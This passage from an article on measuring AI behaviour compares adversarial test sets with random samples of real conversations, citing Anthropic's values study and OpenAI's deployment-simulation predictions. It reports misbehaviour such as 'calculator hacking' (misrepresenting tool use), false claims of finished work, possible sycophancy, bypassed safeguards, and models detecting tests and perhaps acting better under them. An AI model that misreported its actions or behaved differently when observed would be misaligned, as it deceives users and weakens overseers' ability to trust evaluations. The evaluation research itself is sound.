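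Bowman instead recommends choosing the skills and subjects to test, collecting a representative sample of them and checking every example carefully. This is slow but may still be practical. Pretrained models no longer need a large training set for each test, and small tests are now safer because adjusting a model's training settings matters much less. Adversarial examples can still help researchers decide which skills to test.

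Despite this objection, Bowman considers adversarial collection promising as a source of training data and as a way to analyse a model's behaviour or compare the robustness of a known set of models. A developer who trains on the collected failures may therefore still need a different sample to measure how often the trained model fails.

### Values in ordinary conversations

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required judgement and did not rest mainly on facts. To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations, recorded the values that Claude and the user expressed, and classified how Claude responded to the user's values.

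| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No clear values to respond to | 35.7% |

Claude resisted the user's values in 5.4% of these conversations, or about 8% of those where the user's values were clear. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users tried to get harmful, explicit or unethical content.

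A dataset made only of these conflicts would give an unrepresentative picture of Claude's values. When Claude strongly resisted a user, it tended to express values such as "ethical boundaries". Across the whole sample, the most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Others appeared mainly in particular kinds of conversation, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Much of this behaviour involved no conflict, so disagreement-driven curation would tend to leave it out.

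Conversations without conflict can still contain problems. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values in 20.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was an appropriate response to the user or sycophancy, because their method records which values appear but not whether they were right for the situation.

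The sample also contained rare failures. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 in the sample. Huang and colleagues suspected that users had bypassed Claude's safeguards, and they passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams. But the privacy rules removed any feature that only one or a few conversations shared, so the study could not detect the rarest problems.

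### Predicting failures from ordinary traffic

A random sample of past conversations can also show how a new model is likely to behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about tool use. After the new model's release, the team ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the results.

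The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The team fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made the comparison for earlier models afterwards.

One of the comparison methods directly tests disagreement-driven selection. OpenAI had sets of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare after a new model's release. The challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 7 of the 13 cases, about as often as guessing would, while the random sample did so in 12.

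Thirteen cases from one company is a small sample, but the result supports the argument about selected failures. A new model may improve on the prompts its predecessor failed on while getting worse on others.

The random sample had less of an advantage when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were closer to the real rates in 6 of 9 categories than estimates based on challenging prompts. A simpler method assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. The random sample was more accurate than this method in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate overall. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8.

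In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI report that their typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, and less to changes in what users asked.

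Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, also shows why it helps to examine conversations where nobody objected. A user who receives a correct answer has little reason to complain about how the model got it. When Williams and colleagues later applied their automated audit to simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it identified the problem, so it could have warned OpenAI before release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a different approach, which uses people's responses to find unfamiliar failures and so suits failures that users notice.

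Models are also less likely to recognise an evaluation as a test when it uses real conversations instead of artificial ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 99 to 100% of conversations from traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If models behave better when they detect a test, traditional tests will underestimate misbehaviour in real use.

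Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. For three recent GPT-5 models, the predictions were wrong by a factor of less than three on average. This is a useful result for data two to three years old, although some predictions were wrong by a factor of ten.

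Sheahan and Carroll also found that selected and unselected conversations can produce nearly the same ranking of models. Across 11 models, the ranking from unselected conversations had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. One explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also affects behaviour in extreme situations. Another is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as made-up facts, and so provides less evidence about extreme situations than its design suggests. Neither explanation contradicts Bowman, who was criticising tests built from the failures of one particular model.

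### What random samples miss

A random sample is unlikely to contain very rare events. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 100,000. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about 100 times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations. If the failure could kill someone, a developer would have to search for it deliberately.

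Developers can combine random sampling with active selection, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it trained its filter for undesired text. At the rate the team measured, it would take about 294,000 randomly sampled texts to find 50 hateful threats. If active selection made these threats 22 times as common in the sample, the largest gain the team reported for rare categories, about 13,400 texts would be enough. But the team needed the random sample to measure how common hateful threats were in real traffic.

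Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could similarly sample more conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correct for the uneven selection. Suppose a filter flags 1% of conversations as risky, and a developer reviews 50,000 random conversations from the flagged group and 50,000 from the rest. If the developer finds 25 serious failures in the flagged group and none in the other, the estimated overall rate is 0.05% × 1%, or 1 in 200,000. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain half a failure on average.

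The estimate is still uncertain because of the unflagged conversations. Finding no failures among 50,000 of them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.006%, which is 12 times the estimated overall rate. The extra reviews of flagged conversations do not reduce this uncertainty.

Random samples also represent only the people and uses they were drawn from. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A sample of current users cannot close the threat-model coverage gap for groups that do not yet use the system.

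Prediction errors are larger for new uses of AI. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat was a much weaker guide to misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. Prediction errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and hardly any resembled the work people now give to AI agents.

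More recent data can help if some people already use models in the new way. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.4. An untested model acting on live systems could have caused the harm they wanted to predict, so they used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use, its imitation was realistic enough that a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance. The method still starts from recorded sessions, so it cannot cover a tool that no earlier model has used.
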